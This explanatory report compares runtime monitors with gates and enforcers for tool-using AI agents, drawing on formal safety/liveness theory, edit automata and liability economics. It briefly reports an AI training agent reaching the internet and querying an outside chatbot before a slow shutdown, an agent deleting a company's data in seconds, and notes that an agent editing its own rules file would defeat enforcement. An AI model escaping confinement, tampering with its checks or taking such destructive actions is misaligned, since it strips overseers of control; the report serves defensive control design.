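# Why detecting a violation cannot replace preventing it when an agent's actions are irreversible

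## Runs, monitors and enforcers

Runtime monitoring and runtime enforcement are techniques for keeping a computer system within a set of rules while it operates. A monitor watches what the system does and reports whether it has broken a rule. An enforcer sits between the system and the outside world and changes what takes effect, so that the rule holds. The theory of both developed in operating systems and computer security. In 2025 and 2026 researchers have applied it to AI agents, programs in which a language model reads files, sends messages and moves money by calling software tools. A good monitor can seem like an adequate substitute for an enforcer when someone can repair the violations it reports, but the difference matters a great deal when an action cannot be undone.

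The running example is an office assistant with access to a company's files, mailbox and bank account. It can *read* a file, *send* an email, *pay* a bill and *delete* a file, and it chooses when to do each. It can also receive a *confirm*, a message the bank sends to acknowledge a payment, but it does not control when one arrives.

A *run*, also called a trace, is the sequence of actions and events that the assistant produces, such as read, pay, confirm, delete. A *prefix* is the part of a run produced so far, such as read, pay. Some runs end and others have no fixed end, so at any moment an observer can see only a prefix.

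Designers choose what a run includes. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) record the inputs and outputs of each tool call and the state of the tools. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) record user messages, assistant messages, tool calls and tool results, but not the model's internal reasoning. Bare names like "pay" are enough for the office assistant, but a real rule often needs the recipient and the amount too. A rule can only use what the run contains. When Kekatos and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs from public benchmarks, they found that the recordings rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. As a result, a rule such as "no destructive action without an earlier approval" was reduced to flagging every action of a risky type.

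### Two kinds of requirement

A *property* is a requirement that each run meets or breaks on its own, so it can be defined mathematically as the set of runs that meet it. Some reasonable requirements are not properties. Suppose the company wants the assistant's emails to reveal nothing about the salary file. Whether an email reveals something depends on what the assistant would have written if the file had held different numbers, so one run isn't enough to tell. Schneider (2000) makes this point about information flow in general in *Enforceable Security Policies*, and adds that mechanisms said to prevent such flow actually enforce a stricter rule. One such rule is "Never send an email after reading a file", which is a property.

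It is also a *safety property*, the kind that says something bad never happens. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave the definition that most later work uses. Write $\sigma$ for a whole run, $\sigma_i$ for its first $i$ steps and $\beta$ for any continuation. Then $P$ is a safety property if, for every run $\sigma$,

$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\;\forall \beta:\; \sigma_i\,\beta \notin P.$$

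Every run that breaks the requirement has an identifiable point after which no continuation can put it right. The part of the run up to such a point is a *bad prefix*. For the rule against sending an email after reading a file, "read, send" and "read, pay, send" are both bad prefixes, because nothing the assistant does later can change the fact that it sent an email after reading a file.

A *liveness property* says that something good must eventually happen. Alpern and Schneider require that every finite prefix $\alpha$ have some continuation that meets the property:

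$$\forall \alpha\;\exists \beta:\; \alpha\beta \in P.$$

One requirement on the assistant might be that a confirm eventually follows every payment. Even if the bank has sent nothing for a week, its next message may still be the confirm, so no prefix is bad. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) uses the same requirement in a study of tool-using agents.

Adding a deadline can turn a liveness property into a safety property. "A confirm follows every payment within ten steps" is a safety property because a payment followed by ten steps without a confirm forms a bad prefix. Many everyday requirements combine safety and liveness. In "The assistant deletes nothing until a confirm arrives, and a confirm does arrive", the first clause is a safety property and the second is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property.

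### What a monitor reports

A *monitor* reads each executed event and then gives a *verdict* on the run so far. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart) defines three verdicts. The verdict is "violated" if no continuation of the run meets the property, "satisfied" if every continuation meets it, and "undecided" otherwise.

The table follows the assistant through a run of four steps: read, pay, send, confirm. It covers the two requirements already introduced and a third, "no delete before the first confirm", which forbids the assistant from deleting an invoice before the bank has acknowledged the payment.

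| Event | No send after a read | A confirm eventually follows every payment | No delete before the first confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. read | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| 2. pay | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| 3. send | violated | undecided | undecided |
| 4. confirm | violated | undecided | satisfied |

At step 3 the run becomes a bad prefix for the email rule, and the monitor immediately reports the violation. Bauer and colleagues build their monitors to report at the shortest bad prefix, so no monitor that reports only certain violations could report this one sooner. The verdict still stands at step 4. Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, in *An Operational Guide to Monitorability*, treat this as part of what a monitor is. A verdict rests on a finite prefix, and later events cannot revoke it.

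The deletion rule is permanently satisfied at step 4, because a confirm has arrived and any later deletion will come after it. An observer could never conclude the same about the email rule, because however long the assistant has complied, it may still read a file and send an email later. In general, an observer can detect the violation of a safety property in finite time but cannot establish that the property will never be violated.

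The payment rule stays undecided in this run, and would in any other, because a missing confirm may still arrive and a later payment may never be confirmed. The undecided verdict therefore doesn't tell an accountant at the end of the day whether any payment is outstanding. Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier (2011), in *What can you Verify and Enforce at Runtime?*, object to the three-verdict scheme on roughly these grounds and propose finer verdicts that separate "currently true" from "currently false". Under their scheme, the payment rule is currently false after step 2 and currently true after step 4. The formal theory of monitorability addresses which properties a monitor can usefully watch.

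Monitors of this kind already run on records of real agents. Kekatos and colleagues fed recorded tool calls to MonPoly, an existing monitoring program, and blocked nothing. One recording contains a database search, a read, a confirmation for deletion and a deletion. They discard the search and the read, which change nothing, leaving an approval followed by a destructive action. The rule requires an approval before any destructive action, so MonPoly reports no violation. In another recording, the assistant exports data with no approval in the log, and MonPoly reports a violation. Both recordings come from a collection of attacks on agents, so the lack of a report in the deletion case shows only that the run met this rule, not that it was harmless.

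### What an enforcer does

Falcone and colleagues draw a monitor as a box that takes in events and outputs verdicts, and an *enforcer* as a box that takes in events and outputs events. With an enforcer, there are therefore two sequences, the actions the assistant proposes and the actions that take effect, and the property must hold for the second.

Enforcers differ in how they may alter the sequence of actions. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) distinguishes enforcers that can only halt the program from those that can suppress single actions, insert new ones, or do both. Ray studies a *gate*, which must allow, block or replace each proposed action before it executes. Kamath and colleagues built something close to a gate for language-model agents. Their system appends the model's proposed tool call to the current trace and checks whether the longer trace would still comply.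 In one example, a shop's agent must identify a customer before it opens an order. If the trace contains no successful identification, a call to open the order fails the check and the model has to generate a different call.

A good enforcer is *sound*, meaning that whatever takes effect meets the property, and *transparent*, meaning that it leaves compliant runs unchanged. Either is easy to achieve alone. An enforcer that lets everything through is transparent but unsound under the email rule. One that blocks every email is sound, but it changes the compliant run "send, read". Ligatti and colleagues point out that a mechanism that outputs nothing can enforce any property, "but often not in a useful manner". To be both sound and transparent under the email rule, an enforcer must block emails after a read and allow everything else.

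"Unchanged" can be read strictly or loosely. Under the strict reading of Ligatti and colleagues, each action of a compliant run must pass before the enforcer considers the next one. They also give a looser reading, under which the output need only be equivalent to what the program proposed, such as opening two unrelated files in the other order. The choice matters for an enforcer designed to hold back a payment until a later event shows that it may go ahead. They recommend the strict reading where a delay would change what the program does, as in an interactive application that needs an answer before it can continue.

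(The word "soundness" has a second use in this literature. Aceto and colleagues call a *monitor* sound when its verdicts are never wrong. Here the word refers to enforcers unless the text says otherwise.)

### Schneider's two-state automaton

The email rule comes from Schneider, who calls it "No Send after FileRead" and uses it to introduce the *security automaton*, an abstract machine that stores just enough of the prefix to determine whether the next step is allowed.

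The machine for this rule has two states, "no file read" and "file read". It starts in "no file read", where every event except a read leaves it in the same state. A read moves it to "file read", where every event except a send leaves it in the same state. Sending is prohibited there because the state has no arrow for a send. No arrow leads back to "no file read", so one read rules out email for the rest of the run.

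Suppose the assistant proposes send, read, pay, send. The machine starts in "no file read". The first email is not a read, so the machine stays in that state and the email goes out. The read moves it to "file read". The payment is not a send, so the machine stays there and the payment goes through. The machine has no arrow for the second email, so under Schneider's rule the mechanism terminates the program before the email is sent. The actions that took effect are send, read, pay, which is a compliant run.

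The same two-state machine could also serve as a monitor. The only difference is when it receives its input. In Schneider's design, it receives each step before the program takes it. If it receives each step after execution instead, it still has no transition for the same step, but the final email has already been delivered.

Schneider warns that the automaton captures the informal rule only if every way of sending a message counts as a Send, and there may be many, some "buried deep within the bowels of the target". An office assistant, for example, could send the same text in an email, a calendar invitation or a shared document. The rule also treats all files alike, so reading the canteen menu stops the assistant from sending messages just as reading the salary file does.

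*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a more precise descendant of Schneider's machine, built for agents that type commands into a computer's terminal. It attaches a sensitivity label to each file, whereas Schneider's machine keeps a single fact about the whole run. In the paper's example, an agent uploads a harmless status report to an outside website, copies the company's confidential inventory into the report, and then issues the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and denies the second. A filter that looked only at the command could not tell the two uploads apart, because only the prefix, the run up to that point, has changed.

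### Irreversible actions

This report provisionally defines an *irreversible action* as one whose effects cannot be undone. The definition is provisional because reversibility comes in degrees, and for many actions it depends on backups and on who has the authority to use them. It is still enough to distinguish reversibility from permission. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) points out that an agent's permission to call a tool does not establish whether anyone can undo a mistake made with it. In the paper's example, an agent can delete a public message, but the people who read it may still know what it said. The same is true of the office assistant's emails.

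A bad prefix is a record of a run so far that already breaks a rule, whatever happens next, while an irreversible action is one whose effects in the world can't be undone. They are easy to confuse because later events can't fix either, but one can occur without the other. If the assistant deletes an invoice before any confirm has arrived, the run has broken the deletion rule for good, even if a colleague restores the file from a backup a minute later and no harm comes of it. An ordinary email to a customer is irreversible but breaks no rule. An action that is irreversible and also breaks a rule, such as emailing the salary file to a stranger, is the hard case for a monitor.

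## Why a verdict after the action comes too late

Suppose the office assistant reads the salary file and then emails it to a stranger. Even a perfect monitor for the email rule reports the violation only after the email has gone out. By then the stranger has the salaries, so improving the accuracy of this kind of monitor cannot prevent the leak. The argument for this claim has five steps.

1. Every violation of a safety property has a shortest bad prefix, which ends with the violating step. Here it is "read, send". The prefix "read" is not yet bad, because the assistant might never send another email.
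2. A monitor reads executed events, so it can report a definite violation only once the email is in the prefix, which means after the assistant has sent it.
3. No later event turns a bad prefix into a good one. An alarm, a shutdown or an apology would come after "read, send", and the run would still break the rule.
4. If the violating action is irreversible, nobody can repair its effects either.
5. To keep the rule and avoid the damage, something must therefore decide about the email before it goes out, using the prefix so far plus the proposed action.

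The argument's practical importance depends mostly on step 4. Without it, the argument shows only that a monitor cannot keep violations out of the record, and few companies would mind a recorded violation if the deleted invoice were restored a minute later.

Step 5 requires the prefix as well as the action, because the same email is allowed before the read and forbidden after it. In a related point, OpenAI said in July 2026 that when models work unattended for hours or days, checks on individual actions are no longer enough to track the intent of the whole trajectory.

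The conclusion is only that the decision has to happen before the action. It does not establish that the check will be right, or that anything has the power to act on the result.

### Two interfaces, one automaton

Let $u$ be the prefix so far, $a$ the next action, and $u \cdot a$ the prefix with that action added. We can then compare a monitor and a gate as two function calls.

| | Monitor | Gate |
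|---|---|---|
| Call | verdict(*u·a*) | decide(*u*, *a*) |
| Time of the call | after *a* executes | before *a* executes |
| Possible answers | satisfied, violated, undecided | allow, block, replace |
| What the answer can affect | the response to *a* | whether *a* happens |

The right-hand column follows the enforcer design that Basin, Jugé and colleagues give in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*. The enforcer intercepts each action before the system executes it and checks whether the sequence of actions so far would still comply with that action added. They also describe a version in which the system asks for permission and, if refused, continues with a different action. That version suits an agent better than termination does, since an assistant that is refused permission to send an email can usually still pay a bill.

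For the email rule, the gate can reuse the monitor's logic by applying it to an action that has not happened yet:

$$
\text{decide}(u,a)=
\begin{cases}
\text{block} & \text{if verdict}(u\cdot a)=\text{violated},\\
\text{allow} & \text{otherwise.}
\end{cases}
$$

This gate is sound because every run that violates a safety property has a bad prefix, and the gate prevents bad prefixes from forming. It is also transparent because a compliant run has no bad prefix, so the gate blocks nothing. Both claims assume that a program can compute the verdict and that the gate controls every action that could complete a violation.

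Both the monitor and the gate can therefore use Schneider's two-state automaton. It has no arrow for a send after a read, so the monitor returns "violated" for that send and the gate returns "block". After a block, the automaton stays in "file read", and the assistant can do something else.

A log can record whether an action succeeded, but a gate has to allow or block the action before the result is known. If the assistant asks to read a file that doesn't exist, a gate that has already moved to its "file read" state will block later emails even though no file was read. The gate therefore needs to receive the results of the actions it allows.

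A company with a good monitor for a rule like this one therefore already has most of what it needs to build a gate. It still has to make each action wait for the check and block any action that fails.

### How much time a stop has

Someone might reply that a monitor could be connected to an off switch. Many actions take a while to have their full effect, and a quick enough stop could still prevent it. Measured from the moment the action starts, the condition is

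$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{stop}} < t_{\text{effect}}.$$

Here $t_{\text{detect}}$ is the time until a person or system has detected the problem and decided to intervene, $t_{\text{stop}}$ is the time from that decision until the action halts, and $t_{\text{effect}}$ is the time until the effect becomes irreversible. If the bank processes payments overnight, a monitor that detects a bad payment at noon leaves the company all afternoon to cancel it. With an ordinary email, there may be no time to intervene. A gate removes this time limit because the action does not start until the check is complete, but it delays every action, including the harmless ones.

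OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out the company's safeguards from training to deployment, including a central system for stopping jobs on its research infrastructure. According to *Control Room*, OpenAI's description of that system, it halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Models also stop producing output if the system goes down.

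A stop that takes 35 seconds is fast enough for an overnight payment but far too slow for many deletions. At the software company PocketOS, an AI agent deleted data in nine seconds. The comparison is only illustrative, since OpenAI's system had nothing to do with that deletion and 35 seconds is an upper limit for one company's research jobs. But it shows that a stop can be fast for a large computing system and still come after a single command has finished.

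The 35 seconds also cover only $t_{\text{stop}}$. The Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), attributes the delay to caching in the process that checks whether a model may keep producing output, and reports that OpenAI is working to reduce it to zero. Detection would still take time even if this delay were zero.

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in a closed training environment reached the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that the monitoring system raised an alert roughly 12 minutes after the agent's first query got through, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. An automatic stop should then have ended the training run but failed, and staff shut the run down manually about two and a half hours after the alert.

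The slow stop accounts for most of that time, but a faster one would still have come too late. With the same alert and acknowledgement times, a 35-second stop would have left the agent online for more than 15 minutes. If the alert had triggered the stop directly, the agent would still have been online for more than 12 minutes. Nobody can recall a query once an outside service has received it, so $t_{\text{effect}}$ was close to zero for the first query. The monitoring could usefully limit how many more queries followed, but it could not prevent the first.

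### Conditions for stopping a program in time

Schneider studied mechanisms that watch a program, which he calls the target, and terminate it when it is "about to violate" a policy. His account of how to build such a mechanism shows that enforcement requires more than monitoring the target and reacting slightly sooner.

The enforcer must have *control over the target*, the ability to stop the target from taking further steps. It also needs *complete mediation*, which means that every relevant step passes through the enforcer and that the enforcer's input matches what the target actually does. If the assistant can run a script that sends mail through a second server, a gate on the official email tool never receives the request. Finally, the enforcer needs *isolation*, so that the target cannot interfere with it. In Schneider's example, the target must not be able to write to the automaton's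 stored state or its transitions. An assistant that can edit the file containing its own rules would violate this requirement.

Efficiency measures can weaken these protections. Schneider describes a filter that forwards a step to the automaton only if the step would change the automaton's state or has no permitted transition. For the email rule, the filter would keep a long series of harmless payments from reaching the automaton. But a target that corrupts the filter defeats the enforcer without touching the automaton.

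A monitor needs mediation and isolation too, because an incomplete or doctored log leads to wrong verdicts. Enforcement also requires control, which a better log cannot supply.

Under Schneider's example policy of *real-time availability*, nobody may have to wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource, such as a shared printer. This is a safety property, because once someone has waited too long, nothing that happens later can shorten the wait. A monitor with a clock can easily detect the violation, but an enforcer cannot prevent it by stopping the program, because time passes whether or not the program runs.

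If the limit is a number of execution steps instead of seconds, the policy becomes enforceable, because the enforcer can halt the program just before the count runs out and no more steps occur. The halted program will never serve the person waiting for the printer, but the run meets the policy as written.

Basin and colleagues distinguish *controllable* actions, which an enforcer can prevent, from *only observable* ones, which it cannot. They compare two policies involving a clock. The first forbids logins for three time units after a failure. An enforcer can ensure this by refusing logins until enough clock ticks have passed. The second requires a delivery within three time units after every request. If three ticks pass without a delivery, the run still complies, because the delivery could come before the next tick. A fourth tick would violate the policy, and the enforcer cannot prevent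 a tick.

The clock is beyond control in both cases. What separates them is the step that completes the violation, which is a login in one and a tick in the other. Basin and colleagues build this into a stricter definition of safety. Let $U$ be the set of runs that can occur at all, for example those in which time never stops, and let $O$ be the set of only observable actions. For every run $\sigma$ in $U$, they require

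$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i:\; \sigma_i \text{ does not end in } O \;\text{ and }\; \forall \beta:\; \sigma_i\,\beta \notin P \cap U.$$

The first condition is new. It requires that the violation already be certain at a point that does not come right after an event the enforcer could only observe. The second is the familiar condition that no possible continuation can comply.

In the office, "the bank confirms every payment within ten minutes" is a safety property, and a monitor can report each late confirmation to the second. Once a payment has gone out, neither the assistant nor its gate can make the bank confirm it on time. The gate could guarantee the rule by refusing all payments, but that would also block those the bank would have confirmed on time.

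### Warnings before the violation

A monitor can warn before a violation is certain. When the assistant opens the salary file, a monitor could warn that any email sent after that will break the rule. This warning comes before the harm, so it seems to answer the objection that monitors are always late.

Whether the warning is useful depends on what anyone can still do about it. In a run that ends in a violation, the *last prefix from which an enforcer can still force compliance* marks the last point at which the enforcer can guarantee that the property holds by allowing or blocking the actions it controls, whatever other events occur. After that prefix, compliance depends partly on events the enforcer doesn't control.

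For the email rule with a gate on email, that prefix is "read". A warning at this point comes early enough in principle, but the timing condition applies again, and someone has to act on the warning before the assistant sends the email. If the assistant sends it within seconds, a person reading alerts will usually be too late. If software responds to the warning by withdrawing access to email, the company has built an enforcer that acts one step earlier.

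Sometimes the last safe point comes well before the violating step. Suppose the rule is "no delete before the first confirm", and the assistant can schedule a clean-up job that deletes invoices from the company's server at midnight. The gate controls the assistant's tool calls but not the server, and nobody can cancel a job once the server has accepted it. At three in the afternoon, with no confirm yet received, the assistant pays a bill and asks to schedule the clean-up.

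The prefix "pay, schedule" is not a bad prefix, because the bank may still send its confirm before midnight. A correct monitor therefore reports "undecided", and a gate that blocks a request only when a violation is certain lets this one through. If no confirm comes, the server deletes the invoices and the run breaks the rule. The gate's last chance to guarantee compliance was at "pay", before the assistant scheduled anything, when no violation had occurred or was certain.

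To prevent this violation, the gate has to enforce a stricter rule, "schedule no deletion before the first confirm". That rule also blocks runs that would have complied because the confirm would have arrived at six o'clock. The gate could instead hold the request until the confirm arrives, though this option has its own conditions. Like the delivery deadline, the original rule fails the stricter definition of Basin and colleagues because an event that the gate can only observe completes the violation, and until then the run could still turn out to comply.

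If someone *can* cancel the job until midnight, the last safe point moves from the afternoon to just before the deletion. A monitor that reports the missing confirmation at five o'clock then gives a person seven hours to act. Early warning works well here because a controllable action, the cancellation, remains available between the warning and the harm.

The law faces a similar choice about how early to intervene. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, notes that preventing a shooting may mean intervening when someone brandishes a gun. A ban on carrying guns would intervene earlier, but it would also catch many people who would never threaten anyone. Shavell argues that if the state cannot tell who will draw a weapon, it may do better to punish brandishing than to ban carrying. The stricter scheduling rule likewise blocks some harmless jobs, and a company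 has to judge whether the deletions it prevents justify that.

### Whether expected detection can deter

Much of the law works without blocking violations. Drivers stop at red lights partly because they expect a fine if they don't. A monitor that blocks nothing could likewise reduce violations if whoever is responsible expects it to catch them.

Deterrence makes demands on the actor, though. If $g$ is what the actor gains from the act, $p$ the chance of receiving a sanction and $s$ its size, an actor who weighs these up and is neutral about risk will hold back when

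$$p \cdot s > g.$$

The threat of a later penalty can deter an actor only if the actor knows the act is forbidden or dangerous, considers detection likely enough, has enough to lose, and can adjust its behaviour in response. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies closely related factors in the choice between making people pay for harm and imposing safety rules beforehand: differences in knowledge about the risk, a party's possible inability to pay for the harm, the chance that it escapes a lawsuit, and administrative costs.

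Inability to pay matters most when the harm is large. If the chance of being caught is $p$, the fine must be $h/p$ for the expected fine to equal a harm $h$. With a one-in-ten chance, the fine must be ten times the harm, and few actors could pay that for a destroyed archive or a leaked customer database.

Shavell's 2003 chapter gives an example in which an act brings a person a benefit of 50 and has a 10 percent chance of causing harm of 1,000. If the sanction comes only when harm occurs, it deters only a person with assets of at least 500, because a 10 percent chance of losing 500 offsets the benefit of 50. If a sanction is certain to follow the act itself, whether or not harm results, assets of 50 are enough. This is a real advantage of monitors, which can report that the assistant deleted an invoice too early even when a colleague restored the file and nobody suffered. A company can then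 attach consequences to the act without waiting for harm.

When an AI agent breaks a rule, it is less obvious who the actor is. The agent has no assets to forfeit, so a fine falls on the company that runs or supplies it. That company may respond sensibly to the threat of a fine, most likely by requiring dangerous actions to pass a check before the agent can take them. Deterrence then gives the company a reason to add the check, but the check still has to stop the violation.

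Telling a model in its instructions that someone is monitoring it might also make deliberate violations rarer, but it would do little about mistakes. Suppose the assistant deletes an invoice because it mistook another payment's confirm for the one it was waiting for. As far as the assistant can tell, it is following the rule, so the prospect of detection gives it no reason to stop. Shavell discusses a comparable human case, in which a person does not know that an insecticide causes cancer. The threat of a sanction tends to be ineffective against that person, and a state that knows about the danger may prefer to prohibit the product or inform the user. A gate with access to the bank's records is in a similar position to the state, because it can check which payment the confirm belongs to.

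A judgment made after the action can also rest on better information than one made before it. Shavell gives the example of an exposed live wire. If the state does not know how likely anyone is to step on it, a sanction for the resulting harm is more attractive than one for leaving the wire exposed. A company likewise cannot list in advance every email that might embarrass it, so it may have to rely on reviewing the unlisted ones after they are sent. In Shavell's model (*A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, 1984), using both liability and regulation is generally better than using either alone, because regulators lack information and some liable parties escape suit or cannot pay, so neither method by itself reduces risk by the right amount.

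The case for prevention over deterrence is stronger when actions are irreversible. Deterrence can reduce how often an agent leaks the salary file, but when it fails, it does nothing for the people whose salaries were leaked. Shavell prefers to protect a reservoir with a fence when its polluters are hard to catch.

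## What theory says can be detected and what can be prevented

For the rule against sending an email after reading a file, a monitor and a gate can use the same automaton, so a company that can detect violations can also prevent them by running the check before the email is sent. This does not work for every requirement. Researchers have worked out which requirements a monitor can usefully check and which an enforcer can guarantee, and neither set contains the other.

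### Which requirements a monitor can settle

The classical definition of *monitorability* comes from Pnueli and Zaks. A property is monitorable if, whatever has happened so far, some finite continuation would settle the question for good. Write $u$ for the prefix so far, $v$ for a finite continuation and $\beta$ for anything that might come afterwards. Then $P$ is monitorable if

$$\forall u\;\exists v:\;\big(\forall \beta:\; uv\beta \notin P\big)\;\lor\;\big(\forall \beta:\; uv\beta \in P\big).$$

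The left-hand bracket means that $uv$ is a bad prefix, and the right-hand bracket means that every continuation of $uv$ satisfies the property. At least one of the verdicts "violated" and "satisfied" must therefore remain possible at every moment. Once a prefix rules out both, the monitor will return "undecided" forever, and running it any longer is useless.

The definition of monitorability requires only that a verdict remain possible. It does not guarantee that a verdict will arrive or that the monitor will report every violation. Even a requirement that no monitor could judge becomes monitorable if the clause "and the assistant never deletes a file" is added, because a deletion at any moment would show that the combined requirement had been violated. Since a monitorable requirement can still have violations that the monitor would miss, each requirement has to be examined to see which violations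 the monitor would report.

### Which requirements an enforcer can guarantee

Falcone and colleagues give a criterion for enforcement. They have in mind an enforcer with a memory, which can hold proposed actions back and release them later in their original order. It should leave a compliant run as it is and cut a violating run down to its longest compliant prefix. That plan works only if a longest compliant prefix exists, so they make its existence the test. For every infinite run $\sigma$, with $\sigma_j$ for its first $j$ steps,

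$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\;\forall j>i:\; \sigma_j \notin P.$$

Here $\sigma_j$ counts as a complete run that stops after $j$ steps, so the property must be defined for runs that stop as well as runs that never do. For payments, the natural choice is to treat a run that stops with a payment unconfirmed as a violation.

The formula resembles the definition of a safety property but is weaker. A violation of a safety property has a bad prefix, after which *every* continuation fails. The criterion requires only that, from some point on in the single run $\sigma$, stopping at any step would leave the run in violation. A different continuation from the same point might comply.

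Falcone and colleagues prove that the properties that pass this test are exactly the *response properties*, for which an infinite run complies exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes comply. A compliant run may therefore fall out of compliance for a while, but it always returns to compliance. Every safety property is a response property, since its compliant runs never fall out of compliance. "A confirm eventually follows every payment" is also a response property, because the run is out of compliance after a payment and back in compliance after the confirm.

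The result assumes only that the enforcer's memory is finite at any moment and has no fixed limit. It is therefore an upper bound on what any enforcer that aims for the longest compliant prefix could guarantee, whatever mechanism it uses.

### Four requirements compared

The table applies both definitions to four requirements and adds a column for a gate, which must respond to each proposal immediately. A "yes" in either of the last two columns means that kind of enforcer can be sound and transparent for the whole requirement.

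| Requirement | Monitorable | Preventable with holding | Preventable by a gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No send after reading a secret | yes | yes | yes |
| An acknowledgement eventually follows every request | no | yes | no |
| The same, with two requests in a row forbidden | yes | yes | no |
| Eventually only *a*, and never *c* | yes | no | no |

The email rule, narrowed here to secret files, is the easy case. It is monitorable because, after any prefix, reading a secret and then sending an email would violate it permanently. A gate can enforce the rule by refusing the email, and an enforcer that can hold actions doesn't need to hold any here.

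As with payments and confirms, no finite prefix settles whether every request is acknowledged. Falcone and colleagues use this as their example of a property that is not monitorable, yet in their model an enforcer can guarantee it. The enforcer holds each request, along with everything that follows, and releases the whole batch when an acknowledgement appears. If none appears, the request never takes effect, so no request that takes effect goes unacknowledged. A gate cannot guarantee this, because blocking the request disrupts a run in which the acknowledgement was about to come, while allowing it risks the acknowledgement never coming.

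The "no" under "monitorable" depends on the classical definition. Falcone and colleagues propose another, under which a property is monitorable if the verdicts separate finite runs that comply from finite runs that don't. With their finer verdicts, which include "currently true" and "currently false", all the requirements in the table are monitorable. But "currently false" is not a violation, because the next event may reverse it.

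The requirement that every request is eventually acknowledged becomes monitorable if it also forbids a new request while an earlier one is unacknowledged. Two requests with no acknowledgement between them then form a bad prefix, and any unfinished run could continue that way. The monitor still misses some violations. It reports two requests in a row immediately, but if the assistant makes one request and then reads files forever without an acknowledgement, the monitor stays at "undecided" even though the run violates the requirement.

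A gate has the same limit. It can block the second request, but it cannot withdraw the first, which it had to allow because an acknowledgement might have come next. The gate is still useful to a company. If the requests are payments, it ensures that at most one is unconfirmed at any time, though it cannot ensure that the bank ever confirms that payment.

Holding also fails for the last requirement. The assistant may send emails (*b*) for a while, but it must eventually do nothing but read (*a*), and it must never delete anything (*c*). A finite run complies if it ends in a read and contains no deletion.

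Suppose the assistant alternates between reads and emails forever, producing *abababab*... This run violates the requirement because the emails never stop. However, infinitely many of its prefixes comply, such as *a*, *aba* and *ababa*, so it has no longest compliant prefix. An enforcer with a memory releases the first *a* but holds the *b*, since a run ending there would not comply. When the next *a* arrives, the run *aba* complies and might end there, so the enforcer must release both the held *b* and the new *a* to remain transparent. The same thing happens at every later pair, so the enforcer releases the entire violating run even though each decision is correct for the prefix it has seen.

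The requirement is still monitorable, but only because of the clause "never *c*". A deletion at any moment would definitely violate the requirement, and that violation is the only thing the monitor can report. A gate can prevent it by refusing the deletion. Without the clause, the monitor could never reach a verdict on "eventually only *a*".

A gate can prevent every violation that a monitor can definitely report, even though two rows of the table have a "yes" for monitoring and a "no" for the gate. A monitor reports a definite violation only when a bad prefix is complete, and a gate can refuse the step that would complete it. The violations that get past the gate, such as the request nobody answers or the endless alternation of reads and emails, never produce a "violated" verdict either.

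Within this theory, a gate with full control and full information could have blocked every violation that a monitor definitively reports. A monitor can detect a violation that the gate could not have blocked only when one of those two conditions fails. The gate may not control the final step, such as the passage of time in Schneider's availability policy, or the fact that makes an action a violation may not be available until the action has run.

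### How an enforcer holds actions

The best-known model of an enforcer that holds actions is the *edit automaton*. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker reduce it to two operations. It can suppress the action the program proposes or insert an action into the output. It builds its other responses from these. To accept an action, the automaton inserts a copy and then suppresses the original. To halt the program, it suppresses every action from then on.

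The automaton suppresses and stores actions while it is unclear whether they will comply, then inserts them all once the run complies. Meanwhile, the program continues as though its actions had gone through. Ligatti and colleagues call this "feigning" and compare it to a database that writes its changes to a separate file and applies them only when the transaction is complete.

Falcone and colleagues give a method for choosing each operation based on the current verdict. The table shows this method applied to the requirement that combines acknowledgements with the ban on two requests in a row. In this example, the program proposes a request, reads a file, receives an acknowledgement and then makes two more requests.

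| Incoming event | Verdict on the run so far | Operation | What takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| request | currently false | store | nothing |
| read | currently false | store | nothing |
| acknowledgement | currently true | release | request, read, acknowledgement |
| request | currently false | store | nothing |
| request | violated | halt | nothing |

The run that takes effect is "request, read, acknowledgement", the longest compliant prefix of the input. The read was harmless, but the enforcer must preserve order, so the read had to wait behind the request. One slow acknowledgement can therefore hold up all of an agent's work. Holding actions preserves the content and order of a compliant run but not its timing, so it fails the strict reading of transparency.

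An enforcer that can only halt the program can guarantee only safety properties. It cannot let a non-compliant prefix through, because it has no way to correct the run if the program doesn't return to compliance. Ligatti and colleagues prove that edit automata can enforce more, namely the *infinite renewal properties*. As with response properties, an infinite run complies exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes do. One of their examples is the rule that a program that takes any action must eventually perform an audit. An edit automaton enforces this rule by withholding all of the program's actions until the program reaches the audit.

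The theorem also requires that an algorithm can decide whether a finite run complies, and that the empty run complies, since the enforcer starts out having released nothing. In one unusual case, the automaton can enforce a property outside the renewal class. If only one compliant continuation remains and the automaton can compute it, the automaton can ignore the program and produce the rest of the run itself. Ligatti and colleagues think this adds little, and companies probably wouldn't want it.

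A more practical limit concerns payments that overlap. In the table of four requirements, a single acknowledgement answers all earlier requests. Payments normally need one confirm each. Ligatti and colleagues consider a program that must eventually close every resource it opens, and they give a run that begins like this:

open 1, open 2, close 1, open 3, close 2, open 4, close 3, ...

The program eventually closes every resource, so the infinite run complies. But after the first step at least one resource is always open, so no prefix except the empty one complies. An edit automaton that waits for a compliant prefix would wait forever and release nothing. The same thing happens in an accounts department where every payment is eventually confirmed but there is always one awaiting confirmation. An enforcer allowed to reorder unrelated payments could release each one together with its confirmation,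 but that requires the looser reading of transparency, which accepts an equivalent output.

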